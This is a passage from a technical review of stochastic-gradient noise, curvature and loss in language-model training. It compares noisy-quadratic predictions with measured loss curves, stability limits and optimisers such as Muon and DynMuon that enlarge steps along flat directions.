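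Adding noise with s² = 0.01λ to the three-parameter bowl, with the same starting errors and η = 0.05, changes which direction accounts for most of the loss. At step 100, the flat direction still accounts for 91 per cent of the average excess loss. After about 330 steps, noise accounts for half of it. By step 1,000 the loss has stopped falling, and 92 per cent of it lies along the sharpest direction.

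The table shows the floors for the same bowl with a smaller learning rate, and with a running average of the parameters that keeps 98 per cent of its old value at each step.

| Setting | Floor, λ = 10 | Floor, λ = 1 | Floor, λ = 0.1 | Total | Steps to cut the flat error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.05 | 0.00167 | 0.00013 | 0.00001 | 0.0018 | 460 |
| η = 0.025 | 0.00071 | 0.00006 | 0.00001 | 0.0008 | 920 |
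| η = 0.05, averaged | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | about 460 |

Halving the learning rate more than halves the noise floor but doubles the time the error takes to decay along the flat direction. Averaging removes most of the noise along the sharp direction and barely changes how fast the error decays along the flat one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, used this model to predict how optimisers behave at different batch sizes. Setting momentum to 0.9 speeds up progress in very flat directions tenfold, but it also raises the floor about tenfold. With small batches, the learning rate must be lowered to compensate, which cancels the speed-up. In experiments on image classifiers and a small transformer, momentum reduced the number of steps only at large batch sizes, as predicted.

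Zhang and colleagues also calculated the best learning-rate schedule for a noisy quadratic whose i-th curvature is proportional to 1/i, which is close to the tail later measured in the language model. The learning rate stays high for most of the run and then decays roughly exponentially. Presumably, the high rate makes progress along the flat directions, and the decay then removes the noise from the sharp ones.

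### Slow learning or noise

The language model's loss curves favour the noise explanation. Meterez and colleagues fitted the formula L* + A·T^(−b) to their tuned runs, where T is the number of tokens and L* is a limit of about 2.502 shared by all the runs. The exponent b was close to 1 in nearly every run.

Unlearned error alone is unlikely to produce this 1/T curve. In the power-law model of linear regression, unlearned error falls as τ^(−(β−1)/α), so with α near 1, β would have to be near 2, far above the measured values. However, the fit is weaker evidence than it looks because it also estimates L*, and a slightly lower L* would make the same curve look like a slower power law.

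Averaged noise does fall as 1/T. Over a long window of t steps, the error along a direction that has already converged hardly changes overall, so the average of λc + ε must be close to zero. The average of c is therefore about −1/λ times the average of ε, which has variance s²/t. The loss at the averaged parameters is then

$$\tfrac12\lambda\cdot\frac{s^2}{\lambda^2 t} = \frac{s^2}{2\lambda t}$$

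If s² is proportional to λ, averaged noise adds the same loss in every converged direction, however flat. Nearly all directions are in the tail, so nearly all of this loss is there too. The tail can therefore hold most of the remaining loss while the loss curve follows the law for noise.

Under this explanation, flat directions matter because there are many of them and each takes data to estimate. Zhang and colleagues note that when the noise variance equals the curvature, no method can get the expected excess loss below d/(2N), where d is the number of directions and N the number of examples. For 168 million parameters and 3 billion tokens, that is about 0.028 if every token counts as an independent example. The formula covers only directions that have had time to converge. Flatter directions can still have error that training has not yet removed, as the original claim predicts.

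The level of the floor depends on how noise varies with curvature. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) measured this along the 1,000 sharpest directions of single fully connected layers. The noise variance grew as curvature to the power ν, with ν close to 1 for squared error and about 1.4 for cross-entropy. The paper derives bounds of 1 and 2 for ν near a minimum by showing that the noise depends on the average squared curvature of individual examples, whereas the Hessian is the plain average. With cross-entropy, the examples with the largest curvature also align best with the Hessian's sharpest directions, which raises ν above 1.

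At a constant learning rate, the floor along a direction then shrinks as λ^ν, so a direction 100 times flatter has a floor at least 100 times lower. Most of this floor is in the head, so it can't explain the loss measured in the tail. After averaging, the noise along a direction shrinks only as λ^(ν−1). With α at 0.96, a ν of 1.1 to 1.2 would reproduce the measured β of 0.1 to 0.2. That agreement is suggestive at most, since it relies on extrapolating from the sharpest directions of small layers to the tail of a transformer. The end of a cosine schedule is also somewhere between a constant learning rate and full averaging.

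Sampling error is another weakness in the measurement of β. When noise variance equals curvature, the same formula turns the sampling error in a gradient averaged over 10 million tokens into an equal amount of spurious excess loss in each direction. Over the first 10 million directions this would total about 0.5, which is large next to a loss of about 2.5. If the gradient came from the same 10 million tokens as the matrix–vector products, much of the apparent loss in the tail could be sampling error. Repeating the measurement with ten times as many tokens would settle this.

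Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, tried to separate unlearned error from noise using only loss curves. They trained models of up to 300 million parameters with plain stochastic gradient descent. Their formula for the loss adds two terms. The first is the unlearned error, which falls as a power of rescaled time. The second sums the noise from every earlier step, with each step's noise fading as a power of its age. They fitted the formula to one learning-rate schedule, then used it without refitting to predict the loss under another.

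The noise from a step faded with an exponent of 1.017, 0.952 or 0.995, depending on the text collection. In the theory, this exponent equals 2 − 1/α, which puts α between 0.95 and 1.02. The Lanczos measurement, a very different method, gave a value within that range for the Gauss–Newton matrix, 0.96. The Hessian's value of 0.65 would imply an exponent of only 0.46.

The unlearned error in these fits fell more slowly than 1/τ, so the schedule determines whether it or the noise eventually dominates the loss. If the ratio of batch size to learning rate stays constant, the noise levels off and eventually dominates. If that ratio grows at least in proportion to τ, the noise falls roughly as 1/τ or faster, so the unlearned error eventually dominates and the slow directions set the pace.

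The two studies disagree about β, however. In the power-law model, unlearned error falls as a power of time only if β is above 1, but Meterez and colleagues measured values well below 1. Meterez and colleagues trained with Adam, while Wang and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent, so β may differ between their models. Wang's formula also has seven adjustable constants, and different combinations of the two terms might fit a single curve about equally well.

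### How close the runs are to instability

Noise can also slow the flat directions by limiting the learning rate. To find out what limited it, Meterez and colleagues expanded the loss to second order around averaged parameters at 10, 50 and 100 per cent of training, froze Adam's rescaling, and trained on the resulting quadratic for a tenth of the original token budget. They multiplied the learning rate and the batch size by factors from ¼ to 4 and repeated each combination with ten orderings of the data.

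On a quadratic, each step multiplies the error by I − ηH_b, where H_b is the curvature on that batch. Random variation in H_b can make the error grow even when η is below 2/λ_max. Mean-square stability therefore requires both η and η/B to stay below limits, where B is the batch size. Doubling η and B together keeps a run stable if noise sets the limit, but a larger batch doesn't help if step length sets it.

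At batch sizes 1 and 64, the boundary between stable and unstable runs followed a constant ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B. At 1,024 it depended only on the learning rate, which is the same edge of stability as in full-batch training. Halving the learning rate made the quadratic stable in every case, so all the runs were within a factor of two of the limit. Cai and colleagues had found no edge at small batch sizes, but their simulations lasted at most 50 steps, which covers too few tokens at those batch sizes for a slowly growing instability to show.

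Meterez and colleagues had to remove the 1 per cent of sequences with the most extreme curvature, because single spikes otherwise made almost every combination diverge. The spikes come from rare tokens and rarely active neurons, for which Adam's frozen rescaling divides by a number close to zero. The position of the boundary therefore depends partly on this filter.

In a few cases, halving both the learning rate and the batch size made a stable run unstable, which the mean-square limits rule out. The mean squared error can grow even when a typical run is stable. For example, if each step multiplies the error by 0 or −2 with equal probability, the mean squared error doubles at every step, yet nearly every run soon reaches exactly zero. Some of the language-model runs may likewise have been stable only in the typical case, not in mean square.

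### Optimisers that push harder on flat directions

Changing how far an optimiser moves along flat directions tests both explanations. If unlearned error in those directions limits progress, larger steps along them should lower the loss, but steps that are too large should amplify the noise.

The test uses Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Muon decomposes the momentum-averaged gradient matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and makes all the singular values equal. *DynMuon* (Wu, Shah et al., 2026) instead raises them to a power p. Setting p = 1 leaves the averaged gradient unchanged, and p = 0 gives Muon. When p is negative, the directions with the smallest singular values get the largest steps.

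In their simplified model, h is a direction's curvature divided by that of the sharpest direction. Each step reduces the error along that direction by a fraction proportional to h^((p+1)/2) and adds noise with variance proportional to h^(p−1). The table applies these formulas to a direction 100 times flatter than the sharpest.

| p | Relative speed, h = 0.01 | Relative noise variance added, h = 0.01 |
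|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0 (Muon) | 0.1 | 100 |
| −0.25 | 0.18 | 316 |
| −1 | 1 | 10,000 |

Going from Muon to p = −0.25 makes progress along the direction 1.8 times as fast and multiplies its noise by 3.2. This can help late in training, when most of the remaining error should lie in flat directions.

They checked for this by training one weight matrix in a small language model while freezing the others. After about 500 steps, the estimated squared error was larger in the eight flattest directions than in the eight sharpest, both in absolute terms and relative to the noise. This supports version (a) of the claim, about distance, but not version (b), about loss. However, the estimate divides the gradient by the curvature, so equal gradients automatically give a larger estimated error in a flatter direction.

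Switching p from 0 to −0.1 or −0.25 at training step 500 lowered the validation loss. Switching to +0.25 raised it, and switching to −0.75 or −1 made training unstable and much worse. The full method, DynMuon, lowers p smoothly from 1 to −0.25, mostly early in the run. On models of 127 million to 1.1 billion parameters, it reached a target loss in 10.6 to 26.5 per cent fewer steps than Muon, and each step took at most 2.5 per cent longer. Its best validation loss was only 0.009 to 0.019 lower. Keeping p at −0.25 from the start did substantially worse than Muon.

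Larger steps along flat directions therefore speed up training, which would be hard to explain if noise alone set the pace. The gain is modest, and the narrow range of useful exponents fits a model in which noise limits how much these steps can be enlarged. The directions are the singular directions of each weight matrix's update, which may not match the Hessian's eigenvectors.

If noise sets this limit, the best optimiser should depend on the batch size. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, proved that on some noisy quadratics, stochastic gradient descent beats Newton's method at batch size 1 and loses to it at large batch sizes, even when both use their best settings. They found a similar reversal between SOAP and Shampoo, which precondition the gradient in different ways, in language models trained on 1.7 billion tokens. With separate tuning at every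 batch size, SOAP gave the lowest loss at batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, and Shampoo did at 2 million.

Dang and colleagues also tested which directions do worse when the batch size changes mid-run. They branched off from a Muon run and increased the batch size 16-fold and the learning rate fourfold. After another 134 million tokens, the loss was higher than in an unchanged run. For branches that started between steps 1,000 and 9,000, keeping the small-batch updates along only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed 35 to 59.5 per cent of this gap. Doing the same along 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3 per cent.

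The benefit vanished for branches that started at steps 11,000 and 12,000, when the learning rate was decaying. The noisy quadratic would predict this if the sharp directions mattered mainly through noise and overshooting, both of which shrink with the learning rate. Another possible reason, suggested by Dang and colleagues, is that they chose the directions by curvature and ignored differences in gradient noise.
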